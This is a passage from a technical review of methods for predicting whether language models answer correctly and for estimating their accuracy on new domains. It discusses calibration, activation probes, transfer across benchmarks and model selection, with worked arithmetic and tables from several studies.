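The word-embedding predictor did worse than chance on held-out benchmarks, with an AUROC as low as 0.39 for the largest Llama model. A likely reason is that the test pools predictions from different benchmarks. When researchers hold out a hard benchmark, the remaining ones are easier on average, so a predictor with no other information outputs a high number, and for an easy benchmark it outputs a low one. For example, if a model scores 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another of equal size, the source-average baseline predicts 0.2 for every question in the first and 0.8 for every question in the second. The AUROC of the pooled predictions is then 0.2.

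This suggests that the AUROCs come from pooled predictions. If the calibration errors are also pooled, overestimates on one benchmark can cancel underestimates on another. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.6 for every question in two benchmarks of equal size, where the true accuracies are 75% and 45%. The pooled calibration error is zero, but the averaged estimate is off by 15 points on each benchmark.

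An error of 0.037 would then mean that the averaged estimate is off by at most 3.7 points for the 20 benchmarks taken together. The estimate could be off by more on any one of them, and the team with the law questions has only one target domain. If 0.037 were instead an average of errors computed within each benchmark, the result would be much stronger, because the averaged estimate would be off by less than 4 points on a typical new benchmark.

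### One response and expected accuracy

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two kinds of calibration in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. *Response calibration* compares a confidence score with the correctness of a single response. *Capability calibration* compares the score with the model's *expected accuracy* on the question, μ(x), which is the share of responses that would be correct over unlimited samples.

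If a model gets a law question right in 70 of 100 runs, its expected accuracy on that question, μ(x), is about 0.7, but each response is either right or wrong. A predictor that reads only the question cannot predict which response the model will produce, so its best output is μ(x). This holds even if its training data include only one graded response per question, because chance successes and failures average out over similar questions.

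The distinction disappears when one averages over a domain. Let y_i be 1 if the response to question i is right on a given run and 0 if it is wrong. The expected value of y_i is μ_i, so

E[(1/n) Σ y_i] = (1/n) Σ μ_i

The accuracy of a single run therefore equals the mean expected accuracy, apart from random variation. If the responses are independent, the standard deviation of that variation is √(Σ μ_i(1 − μ_i))/n, which is at most 0.5/√n. That bound is 1.6 points for 1,000 law questions and 5.3 points for a set of 90. An averaged estimate can be used for either quantity.

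Brier scores for individual questions do depend on whether predictions are compared with single responses or with expected accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected Brier score against single responses equals the Brier score against expected accuracy plus the average of μ(1 − μ), where μ is the model's expected accuracy on a question. If μ = 0.7 and a predictor outputs 0.7, its expected score is 0.21 against single responses and 0 against expected accuracy, although no predictor that reads only the question could do better. Brier scores from studies that use different targets are therefore not comparable.

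Expected accuracy also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. When Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature to a half and then a quarter of the recommended value, mean accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points across three models and three datasets. Such a difference in temperature would add little to the error of an averaged estimate.

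### Probes that read the question's activations

A language model computes activations for the whole question before it writes the first word of its answer. A probe on these activations is therefore a question-only predictor, and running it takes less compute than generating a single token. Cencerrado and colleagues (2025) studied linear probes of this kind in *No Answer Needed*. Yang and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that such probes perform poorly outside the domain they were trained on.

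A predictor can use activations from a model other than the one under test. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) fed each question to an open model and used its activations to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. With activations from Qwen3.5-122B, they predicted GPT-5's correctness with an AUROC of 0.84. Across 11 large models, their best network had a mean AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best predictor based on embeddings. A team could therefore use a probe for a commercial system whose weights it cannot access. But Varshney and colleagues put questions from each benchmark in both the training and test sets, so their figures belong with the random-split results and do not measure transfer.

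Yang and colleagues measured transfer by training linear probes on one dataset at a time to predict expected accuracy, then testing each probe on seven datasets. They measured the true expected accuracy on each question from 100 responses. TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual recall, GSM8K, MATH and AIME are mathematics tests of increasing difficulty, and MMLU and GPQA are exams in many subjects. The table gives the Brier scores against expected accuracy for gpt-oss-20b, the largest of their three models. Each row is a training set and each column is a test set.

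| Trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| SimpleQA | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| MATH | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| AIME | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
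| MMLU | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| GPQA | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| *Random guess* | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| *True accuracy* | 65% | 4% | 96% | 96% | 69% | 84% | 67% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently to other domains. Their baseline, a random number between 0 and 1 for each question, is easy to beat. Its expected score is always 1/12, or 0.083, which is worse than always predicting 0.5. Even so, the probe trained on MATH did slightly worse than this baseline on AIME, which is also a mathematics test.

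The low Brier scores in mathematics also do not show that the probe improves on the source-average baseline. The model under test answers about 96% of the questions correctly on both GSM8K and MATH, so the baseline would estimate its accuracy on one from its accuracy on the other almost perfectly.

The Brier scores also limit how accurate the averaged estimate can be. The probe trained on GSM8K and tested on SimpleQA scored 0.86. Each prediction differs from the expected accuracy by at most 1, so the squared gap is never larger than the gap, and the average gap must be at least 0.86. Predictions that are too low can account for at most 0.04 of this, because the expected accuracies average 0.04 and no prediction is below zero. The averaged estimate must therefore be at least 82%, while the true accuracy is 4%.

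The probe trained on TriviaQA did much better on SimpleQA. The squared error of the averaged estimate cannot exceed the Brier score of 0.09, so the estimate is at most 30 points too high, while the source-average baseline would be about 61 points too high. This probe clearly detected that the SimpleQA questions were harder. TriviaQA may be a better training set because the model gets many of its questions right and many wrong, whereas it gets few GSM8K questions wrong, which leaves the probe few failures to learn from.

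Combining training sets sometimes helped. A probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K scored 0.08 on MMLU, better than the probe trained on MMLU. But on MATH it scored 0.06, worse than a probe trained on either set alone. For Qwen3-8B, adding GSM8K to TriviaQA made the scores on both MMLU and GPQA worse.

### Good rankings with wrong averages

Real results also show that ranking questions well doesn't guarantee getting the average right. In the held-out-benchmark test of Zhou and colleagues, questions were much easier to rank for GPT-4o than for o1 (AUROC of 0.83 against 0.71), but the calibration error was also higher for GPT-4o (0.058 against 0.015).

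Zhou and colleagues also tested a formula that needs no trained predictor, and it separates the ranking from the average more cleanly. For each of the 18 demands, they estimate the model's ability a, which is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a question has demand d, the formula turns the difference into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)). It then combines the 18 probabilities and a number for how guessable the question is into one prediction, using a generalised mean:

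S = ((1/19) Σ p_i^r)^(1/r)

Setting r to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and as r approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which gives more influence to the lowest values. For o1, the formula had an AUROC of 0.734 with r = 0.25 and 0.733 with the geometric mean, so the rankings were equally good, but the calibration error was 0.071 with r = 0.25 and 0.312 with the geometric mean. The team could not have used AUROC to decide which version to trust. The geometric mean of unequal numbers is always lower than the result with r = 0.25, so switching to it also lowers the averaged estimate.

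## Transfer tests of predictors that read the answer or the model's internal states

Once the model under test has answered the target questions, a correctness predictor can also read the answers or the activations that produced them. This extra input can reveal mistakes in a particular answer, but it also lets the predictor learn more patterns that hold only in the source tasks.

### Training on graded answers

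Xiao and colleagues build their text predictor from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and compute the loss only on the final "yes" or "no" of each training example. Training changes only a small set of added weights, so the predictor keeps most of what Qwen3-8B encodes about subjects such as history and chemistry. It can therefore assign a low probability to a false statement on a subject that the source tasks didn't cover.

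A probe starts from activations instead. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, ran each question and answer through gemma-2-2b-it, the small model that had written the answer, and recorded the 2,304 activations of its final layer at the last token. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the whole question and answer. They rescaled the activations to a common range, which gives a vector z, and fitted

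g = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

The 2,304 weights in w and the constant b are all that training adjusts.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) show a model its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and probe the model's activations just before it replies. Their probe uses only the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that best separate right from wrong answers in the training data.

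### Shortcuts

In training, a predictor can learn to rely on any pattern that accompanies right answers in the source tasks, even one that has nothing to do with being right. This is called *shortcut learning*. Suppose half of the source answers are short and right 90% of the time, and the other half are long and right 60% of the time, because the model tends to ramble when it is guessing. A predictor could do fairly well from length alone, by giving every short answer a 90% chance of being right and every long one 60%. Legal answers tend to be long even when they are good, so suppose 900 of the 1,000 law answers are long and 74% of these are right, while 84% of the 100 short ones are. The model's accuracy is 75%, but the averaged estimate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63%. Short answers are still right more often than long ones, so the AUROC stays above chance and doesn't reflect the 12-point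 error.

Format can have the same effect. An answer that names no option is usually wrong on a multiple-choice test, but a missing option letter isn't evidence of an error on an open-ended law question.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked language models whether they could solve a problem. They then trained simple classifiers to predict success from countable features of the text in which the models weighed their chances, such as hedging words and digits. The length of this text was the most influential feature. Longer deliberation was associated with wrong answers, clearly in mathematics but hardly at all in factual retrieval. The classifiers had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.77 on the benchmark that supplied their training data, but most were near 0.5 on other benchmarks. The exceptions were transfers between two mathematics benchmarks (0.64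 and 0.68) and from SQuAD, a set of factual questions, to LegalBench (0.67, but 0.51 in the other direction).

The wording of an answer can also be useful evidence of whether it is correct. Xiao and colleagues predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU correctly. The AUROC was 0.735 with the question alone, 0.810 with the letter of the chosen option added, and 0.857 with the full response added. They attribute the last gain to phrasing, but a full response also contains the model's reasoning, so the predictor may have detected mistakes in it. The expected calibration error fell only from 0.030 to 0.017. This error is an upper limit on the error of the averaged estimate, so the question-only estimate was already within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy. On familiar questions, reading the answer helps much more with finding individual mistakes than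 with estimating how many there are.

### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues trained a separate predictor on the graded answers of each of eight models, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and one general predictor on all the answers together. Every predictor started from Qwen3-8B, and the test questions were new to all of them. On MMLU, the general predictor had a mean AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the specific ones. Their calibration errors were almost the same, at 0.024 and 0.026, so the general predictor's advantage was nearly all in ranking.

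Part of that advantage comes from training time, since the general predictor went through eight times as many examples as each specific one. When Xiao and colleagues let both kinds train until they began to overfit, the general predictor's lead for Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018, and its calibration error was higher, at 0.035 compared with 0.023.

The general predictor also worked on models whose answers it had never seen. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876 and its calibration error was 0.017, both better than those of a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, its AUROC of 0.877 matched that of the predictor trained on that model's answers, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.029 compared with 0.022. Its averaged estimate must therefore have been within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy for both models. This is good evidence that the predictor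 doesn't need retraining when a new model comes out, at least for familiar kinds of questions.

One reason for this may be that the predictor mostly judges the answer itself. When Xiao and colleagues trained a version without the name of the model under test, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847 and the calibration error didn't change. (These versions read just the question and the option letter, so they could not recognise a model by its style.)

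The good calibration depends on the training batch size, which is the number of examples the predictor processes before each update of its weights. For one predictor, the calibration error was 0.025 with batches of 16, but 0.146 with batches of one and 0.102 with batches of 128. The version trained with batches of one was the best at classifying answers as right or wrong, with 81.0% accuracy against 79.2% for batches of 16. Choosing the batch size by classification accuracy would therefore select the version whose average prediction could be furthest from the language model's true accuracy.

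### Whether a model has special knowledge of its own errors

A model may have information about how it reached its answers that no other model has, which could make it the best judge of them. Xiao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two large models to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. The table gives the AUROC for the question alone, then for the question and answer.

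| Model under test | Predictor built from Qwen2.5-72B | Predictor built from Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 / 0.838 | 0.732 / 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.753 / 0.875 | 0.747 / 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's higher accuracy on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), which helps it recognise wrong answers. When the predictors see only the question, Qwen's lead over Llama is larger on Qwen's own results (0.031) than on Llama's (0.006), which could be a trace of self-knowledge. But when they also see the answers, its lead is larger on Llama's results. A test of five smaller models without fine-tuning gave a similar result. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, and it predicted its own correctness least well.

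Moran and Whiting reached a similar conclusion with 20 models and six benchmarks. In seven cases, they asked one model 20 times whether it could answer each question, and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. They compared this with the share of "yes" replies when all the models gave one judgment each. The pooled judgment ranked the questions better in six of the seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the pool and 0.622 for the model's own replies. In the seventh case, GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the two were nearly equal. They measure only ranking, and define "calibration" as whether confidence puts the items in the right order, so their results don't show whether either share would be close to the true accuracy.

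When Moran and Whiting asked reasoning models whether they could solve a mathematics problem, the models often solved it first and based their answer on that attempt. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, though the results at first seemed to show it, because the model has to do the task. The distinction matters less for estimating accuracy, since confidence based on an attempt is still informative.

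Alves and Vermeersch's probe of the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.88 on held-out questions from its training datasets, while predictors that read only the text had 0.80. The gap could come from private information about the answer in the activations, or from the small encoder that the text-only predictors used. That encoder turned the passage, the question and the answer into three separate vectors, so it could not compare them word by word, whereas the probe used activations from a language model that had read all three together. A fair test would fit a second probe to another language model's activations on the same text.

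Gulati and Wunder compared a probe with the same model's stated judgment, using three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. When a person can review only 5% of the answers, selecting them with the probe catches 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than selecting them by the probability the model gives to "yes". The activations therefore contain useful information that is missing from the reply. But Gulati and Wunder point out that the probe may detect what the model represents as true instead of what is true, since the two usually agree in the training data. Such a probe would give a high score to all 80 out-of-date answers in the amended statute example.

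### From one dataset to another

The general predictor of Xiao and colleagues transferred much less well to a new dataset than to new models. They trained it on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, a dataset of open factual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.896 and its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.905 and 0.029 for a general predictor trained on TriviaQA itself. It therefore ranked answers almost as well, but its averaged estimate of accuracy could be off by as much as 10.5 percentage points.

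Xiao and colleagues then recalibrated the predictor on 5% of TriviaQA by fitting a curve that converts each output into the observed share of right answers at that level. The calibration error fell to 0.031 and the AUROC stayed the same. That 5% is about 700 graded answers. A team with that many randomly chosen graded answers could report the share that were right, with an average error of at most about 1.5 percentage points. Recalibration is useful for deciding which answers to trust, but with that many labels it adds little to an estimate of overall accuracy.

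Training on both datasets improved the AUROC on each, but for Llama 3.1 8B it raised the calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.029 to 0.046.

### Probes and text-only predictors on six new datasets

Alves and Vermeersch wanted a system that accepts every answer whose score is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person for review. They trained their predictors on about 75,000 graded answers, nearly all from SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer in a short passage. On held-out questions from the same datasets, the system could use the probe's scores to accept 62.1% of the answers while keeping 95% of the accepted ones correct. On six datasets the probe had not trained on, that share fell to 20.7%, even with a new threshold chosen using the correct answers. With the text-only predictors, the share fell from between 9% and 23% to at most 0.4%.

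These figures make the decline in ranking quality look worse than it was. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.88 to a mean of 0.82, and the text-only predictors' AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.73. The model under test was also less accurate on the new datasets (65% instead of 81%), which makes it harder to find a large group of answers that are 95% correct. In addition, a high accuracy target depends only on the answers with the highest scores, whereas Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC reflects performance averaged over every possible cut-off.

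Calibration was poor even on the familiar datasets, where the probe's expected calibration error was 0.22. Its outputs were consistently too low, so their average must have been about 59% when the true accuracy was 81%. Two choices in the set-up explain this. The first is that Alves and Vermeersch gave right answers only a third of the weight of wrong ones in the loss, to compensate for there being three times as many. If the true chance of a right answer in some group is η and right answers have weight w, the output that minimises the loss is

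g = wη / (wη + 1 − η)

With w = 1/3, the predictor outputs 0.75 for a group that is right 90% of the time and 0.5 for a group that is right 75% of the time. Such weighting is common in classifier training. It preserves the ranking but distorts the average unless one corrects for it afterwards.

The second is grading. The training questions had one reference answer each, while the test questions often had several, so an answer could more easily count as right. With a single reference, accuracy on the test questions would have been 74% instead of 81%, so grading accounts for about 7 of the 22 points. In the bias formula, this is relation shift, although neither the questions nor the model had changed.

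Refitting the probe's outputs with two parameters reduced the calibration error to 0.006, but the refit used graded answers from the same datasets. For the six new datasets, Alves and Vermeersch report precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the system accepts) at a threshold of 0.5, but no calibration error. The share of answers that scored above 0.5 equals accuracy × recall / precision. For TextbookQA it is 0.62 × 0.21 / 0.89, or 15%. The table gives the results for the probe and for the text-only logistic regression, which used the same kind of weighting. The published figures for RACE, the sixth dataset, are too coarsely rounded to include.

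| Dataset | True accuracy | Probe: AUROC | Probe: share above 0.5 | Text-only: AUROC | Text-only: share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Familiar datasets* | 81% | 0.88 | 65% | 0.80 | 67% |
| BioASQ | 73% | 0.78 | 64% | 0.67 | 71% |
| DROP | 50% | 0.76 | 32% | 0.67 | 71% |
| DuoRC | 60% | 0.82 | 35% | 0.73 | 54% |
| RelationExtraction | 82% | 0.90 | 82% | 0.82 | 86% |
| TextbookQA | 62% | 0.82 | 15% | 0.75 | 46% |

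The probe's scores shifted between datasets for reasons unrelated to accuracy. On DuoRC and TextbookQA, the model was about equally accurate and the probe ranked answers equally well, yet 35% of the answers scored above 0.5 on one dataset and 15% on the other. These shares can't be used directly as accuracy estimates, because the weighting lowers all the scores.

A crude correction is to add the 16 points by which the probe's share fell short on the familiar datasets. The corrected figures are off by 13 points on average across the five new datasets, and by 31 points on TextbookQA. Adding 14 points to the text-only predictor's share in the same way gives an average error of 15 points, and assuming the familiar datasets' accuracy of 81% everywhere gives 16. Averaging properly recalibrated probabilities might do better than counting, but on this evidence a probe with an AUROC above 0.75 on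 every dataset may estimate accuracy only slightly better than the source-average baseline.

### Recognising hard problems

Code is convenient for these tests because one can grade a program by running it. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs for each problem. The models then judged each program with a "yes" or "no". The predictors estimated either whether the program was correct or whether the model's verdict was correct. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, which has competition puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries.

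A probe trained to predict the correctness of Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench programs had an AUROC of 0.656 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself. Campos and colleagues conclude that program correctness transfers between benchmarks. But transfer was weaker in the other direction. On LiveCodeBench, a probe trained on BigCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.844 for a probe trained on LiveCodeBench. The model's own probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.815 without any training.

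They also found that much of this success comes from recognising hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read the activations before the model had written any code had an AUROC of 0.891, almost the same as the 0.895 for a probe that read the finished program. When they compared only programs written for the same problem, the first probe's AUROC was 0.514, close to chance, and the second's was 0.620. For gpt-oss-20b, reading the finished program helped, with an AUROC of 0.781 within problems, but this fell to 0.623 when the programming language changed.

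A predictor that only identifies hard problems cannot help someone choose between two programs for the same problem. This limitation matters less for the averaged estimate, which needs only the success rate on each problem.

A model's success rate on the same problem may change with the programming language. Qwen3-Coder's programs passed the tests 42% of the time in Python but only 24% of the time in C++, on sets drawn from the same collection of problems. A predictor that had learned each problem's difficulty in Python could rank the C++ programs well and still overestimate accuracy by about 18 points. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.790 on average when the language changed. Campos and colleagues report only AUROC, so we can't tell from their results how far the average prediction moved.

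Predictors of verdict correctness did worse. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUROC was 0.829 on LiveCodeBench but 0.478 when transferred to BigCodeBench. The published pass and acceptance rates suggest that the probe may detect little more than the verdict itself. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of the model's programs pass, but it accepts only 45% of them. Together with its accuracy as a judge, these figures imply that its "yes" verdicts are right about 89% of the time and its "no" verdicts about 27%. A predictor that simply ranked every "yes" above every "no" would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.81. On BigCodeBench, the corresponding figures are 59% for "yes" and 64% for "no", so the same predictor would have an AUROC of about 0.48.

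This verdict-only rule would estimate the model's accuracy as a judge on BigCodeBench at 53%, when the true figure is 62%. That 9-point error is large but not extreme for a predictor that ranks no better than chance, though the source-average baseline would be slightly closer, at 55%. Qwen3-Coder's probe also fell to chance, from 0.699 to 0.480, but the explanation doesn't apply there because the model's two verdicts were about equally reliable on LiveCodeBench.

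Campos and colleagues tried to make the probe more robust by restricting it to the six directions in activation space that most directly control the model's verdict. They found these directions by copying activations from one program's run into another's and checking whether the verdict changed. For Qwen3-Coder, the restriction raised the AUROC for verdict correctness from 0.668 to 0.728 in transfer between languages. It did not reliably improve results for gpt-oss-20b or in transfer between benchmarks.

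### Why the losses differ

On a new dataset, the AUROC of Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuned predictor fell by about 0.01, while Moran and Whiting's classifiers mostly fell to chance. The fine-tuned predictor probably held up better because Qwen3-8B encodes enough facts to identify many wrong answers in TriviaQA. Even before fine-tuning, this kind of yes-or-no score had an AUROC of 0.839 there. A classifier that counts words and digits has no such facts to use when the patterns it learned stop holding. The fine-tuned predictor may therefore do less well on specialised law questions, where Qwen3-8B would often fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues also tested only one pair of datasets, both of which depend heavily on factual knowledge.

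Studies also differ in the baseline they use to measure the loss from transfer. Xiao and colleagues compare their transferred predictor with one trained on the target dataset, using the same questions for both. Alves and Vermeersch compare results on new datasets with results on the old ones, which mixes the loss from transfer with any difference in how hard the answers are to rank. Gulati and Wunder found that moving between their two mathematics datasets, in either direction, lowered the probe's AUROC for all three models relative to training on the target. But the numerical precision of the weights and the permitted length of the answers changed along with the dataset, so the loss isn't due to the questions alone. Gulati and Wunder study a fixed review budget, for which only the order of the scores matters, and their transfer result concerns only ranking.

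One way to avoid learning the wrong patterns is not to train a predictor. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, combine three measures of how a model produced its answer, two based on activations and one on token probabilities. On mathematics problems, their score had a mean AUROC of 0.774 across five models, compared with 0.701 for the best of twelve rival methods. The method still needs some graded answers to choose the weights of the three measures for each subject area. They evaluate only how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The score lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a probability. For example, the part based on token probabilities is 1/(1 + L), where L is the average negative log probability per token. If L is 0.25, this part equals 0.8, whether the model gets 80% of such questions right or 30%.

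## Held-out-task experiments that average a trained predictor's outputs

Transfer tests evaluate a predictor item by item. Leave-one-task-out tests can compare the averaged estimate with the model's actual accuracy on the held-out task, but each task gives only one such comparison per model, however many questions it contains.

### Three scores for a new task

In 2023, Shnitzer and colleagues ran such a test on 29 datasets from HELM, a public collection of tests for language models. The tasks ranged from sorting tweets to answering law-school admission questions. The experiment used 18 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the best on average was Llama 2 70B. Each model had its own nearest-neighbour predictor.

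To choose a model for the held-out task, they gave every model a score and picked the highest. They compared three scores:

S1 = (1/n) Σ g(x_i)

S2 = the share of items on which g(x_i) is above a threshold, such as 0.5

S3 = S2·p + (1 − S2)(1 − p)

S1 is the averaged estimate, and S2 is the share of items that the predictor marks as right. S3 is meant to correct S2 for the predictor's mistakes, using p, the share of its yes-or-no predictions on the new task that are correct. If every prediction has the same chance p of being correct, the items marked "right" contribute S2·p to the share of right answers. The items marked "wrong" contribute (1 − S2)(1 − p), because a share 1 − p of them are actually right.

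For example, if S2 is 0.70 and p is 0.59, then S3 is 0.70 × 0.59 + 0.30 × 0.41, or about 0.54. Rearranging the formula shows what the correction does:

S3 − 0.5 = (2p − 1)(S2 − 0.5)

With p at 0.59, the score keeps only 18% of its distance from one half, so S3 always lies between 41% and 59%, whatever the model's usual accuracy. Even a model that scores 85% on every source task gets an estimate of at most 59%. If the predictor is poor, falling back on the source average would make more sense than falling back on 50%.

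S3 can also be wrong when p is exactly right, because "right" and "wrong" verdicts are rarely equally reliable. In the original law example, where g is calibrated, true accuracy and S1 are both 70% and S2 is 60%. The predictor's verdicts are correct on 540 of the 600 questions at 0.9 and 240 of the 400 at 0.4, so p is 0.78. S3 is then 0.60 × 0.78 + 0.40 × 0.22, or 56%, so the correction moves the estimate further from the true accuracy than S2 was.

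### Estimating the predictor's accuracy from distance

Without answers for the new task, p is unknown too. Shnitzer and colleagues estimated it from the task's distance to the source tasks, a simple case of regression on features of a whole dataset. They defined a task's distance as the average distance from its questions to their 19 nearest neighbours in the other tasks. They held out each source task in turn and recorded its distance and the predictor's accuracy on it. To get examples at shorter distances, they repeated this with some of the held-out questions moved into the training data, which produced 4,200 pairs of distance and accuracy for each model. They then estimated p for a new task as a weighted average of these accuracies, with the most weight on pairs whose distance was similar to the new task's.

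These estimates of p were off by 0.116 on average. An error in p changes S3 by |2·S2 − 1| times as much, so an error of 0.116 moves S3 by 4.6 percentage points if S2 is 0.70 and by 10.4 percentage points if S2 is 0.95.

### Results on the 29 tasks

The correlations in the table are between the 18 models' scores and their true accuracies on one held-out task, averaged over the 29 tasks. The last column gives the mean accuracy of the models that each method selected.

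| Method | Correlation with true accuracy | Accuracy of the selected model |
|---|---|---|
| S1 (averaged estimate) | 0.685 | 66.2% |
| S2 (count) | 0.636 | 67.6% |
| S3 with estimated p | 0.727 | 69.4% |
| S3 with true p | 0.799 | 73.5% |
| Always Llama 2 70B | – | 68.8% |
| Best model for each task | – | 77.3% |

S1 and S2 both selected worse models than always using Llama 2 70B. S3 did slightly better than that baseline, with the help of an extra rule that replaced Llama 2 70B only when the estimated chance of an improvement was above 60%. It ended up with Llama 2 70B on 48% of the tasks. The version with the true p did much better, but it needs the missing answers.

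The predictors' yes-or-no predictions were correct 59% of the time on held-out tasks. The 18 models' average accuracy over the 29 datasets was also 59%, so a predictor that marked every answer as right would have done equally well. The correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 therefore probably reflect the models' overall strength more than any ability of the predictors to tell which questions the models would get right.

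The same may be true of the improvement from S2 to S3. If p were the same for all 18 models and above one half, S3 would be a linear function of S2 and the correlation would not change, so the improvement must come from differences in p between models. A predictor that mostly answers "right" is correct more often about a strong model than a weak one, so p may partly be a proxy for the model's past accuracy. Shnitzer and colleagues don't report the correlation from ranking the models by their average on the source tasks.

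They also tried adding graded questions from the new task to the training data, up to 50 per task. Adding 5% of the task's questions raised the predictors' accuracy from 0.59 to 0.65, and all three scores selected better models. With more questions, S1 overtook S3. They attribute this to a nearest-neighbour predictor being well calibrated on questions like those it has already seen, which makes its probabilities more useful to average. The estimate of p improved much less. They used the labels only as training data, not to correct the average directly.

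S3's correlation with true accuracy was close to 1 for tasks near the source data and sometimes much lower for distant ones. Many of the nearby tasks were near because some of their questions had been moved into the training data. Shnitzer and colleagues take the result as a reason to collect more benchmarks, but it reflects the effect of having labels from the target domain at least as much as the effect of having more benchmarks.

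None of these figures is an estimation error, and a bias shared by all the models would leave the correlations unchanged. The true accuracies are also uncertain because 11 of the 29 datasets have only 40 questions, which gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points at an accuracy of 60%.

### Where the nearest neighbours come from

Later work helps explain why nearest-neighbour predictors do poorly on new tasks. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, held out each source of questions in two large collections, RouterBench and SPROUT, and looked up the 100 nearest neighbours of each held-out question. On average, a single other source supplied 78% of the neighbours in RouterBench and 84% in SPROUT.

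An average over such neighbours is close to the model's accuracy on the source task whose text is most similar to the new task's. Suppose 80% of the law questions' neighbours are contract problems, and the model scores 85% on contract problems and 60% on the tasks the other neighbours come from. If the neighbours are typical of their tasks, the averaged estimate is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%, even if the law questions are far harder than the contract problems.

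Torti and colleagues found that the source with the most neighbours rarely predicted the differences between models best. Answer format seems to be part of the reason. About 24% of the neighbours in RouterBench and 41% in SPROUT had a different format from the held-out question, such as multiple choice instead of free text. Guesses are correct much more often on multiple-choice questions, so mixing formats can distort the average.

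Torti and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with the activations of a language model that had read the question. Neighbours now shared the question's format 99.9% of the time in RouterBench and 90% in SPROUT. The mean squared error of the predicted scores on individual questions fell by 14% in RouterBench and 22% in SPROUT. The lower error is encouraging for averaged estimates, but they evaluate the choice of model, using accuracy minus a penalty for cost. When they ignored cost, no method that chose a model for each question beat always using the best single model.

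Two other recent studies suggest that predictors mainly learn how strong each model is overall. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) finds that current methods for choosing a model pick up coarse patterns of capability more than differences between individual questions. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) trained predictors on one of 11 HELM scenarios and applied them to the others. The predictors could often rank models on a given question. When they ranked questions for a given model, the AUROC was close to 0.5, even though the published figures are for the 90th percentile of models and so overstate typical performance.

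### Ranking cities and product categories

The team with the law questions has one model and wants to know how well it does in a new domain. Rammouz and colleagues study a closer problem because they keep the model fixed and rank domains. One of their datasets has over 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities, which a model labels as offensive or not. The other has Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, which a model labels as positive, neutral or negative. They tested a linear classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a small language model), GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

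For each city or category, they trained or prompted a correctness predictor with the model's right and wrong answers from that domain alone, and estimated accuracy in the others. They compared the ranking of the domains by estimated accuracy with the true ranking using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The table gives the average correlation over the 15 training domains.

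| Correctness predictor | How it estimates accuracy | Tweets | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | averages probabilities | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Linear model | averages probabilities | 0.126 | 0.346 |
| GPT-4o-mini | counts verdicts | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | counts verdicts | 0.625 | 0.392 |
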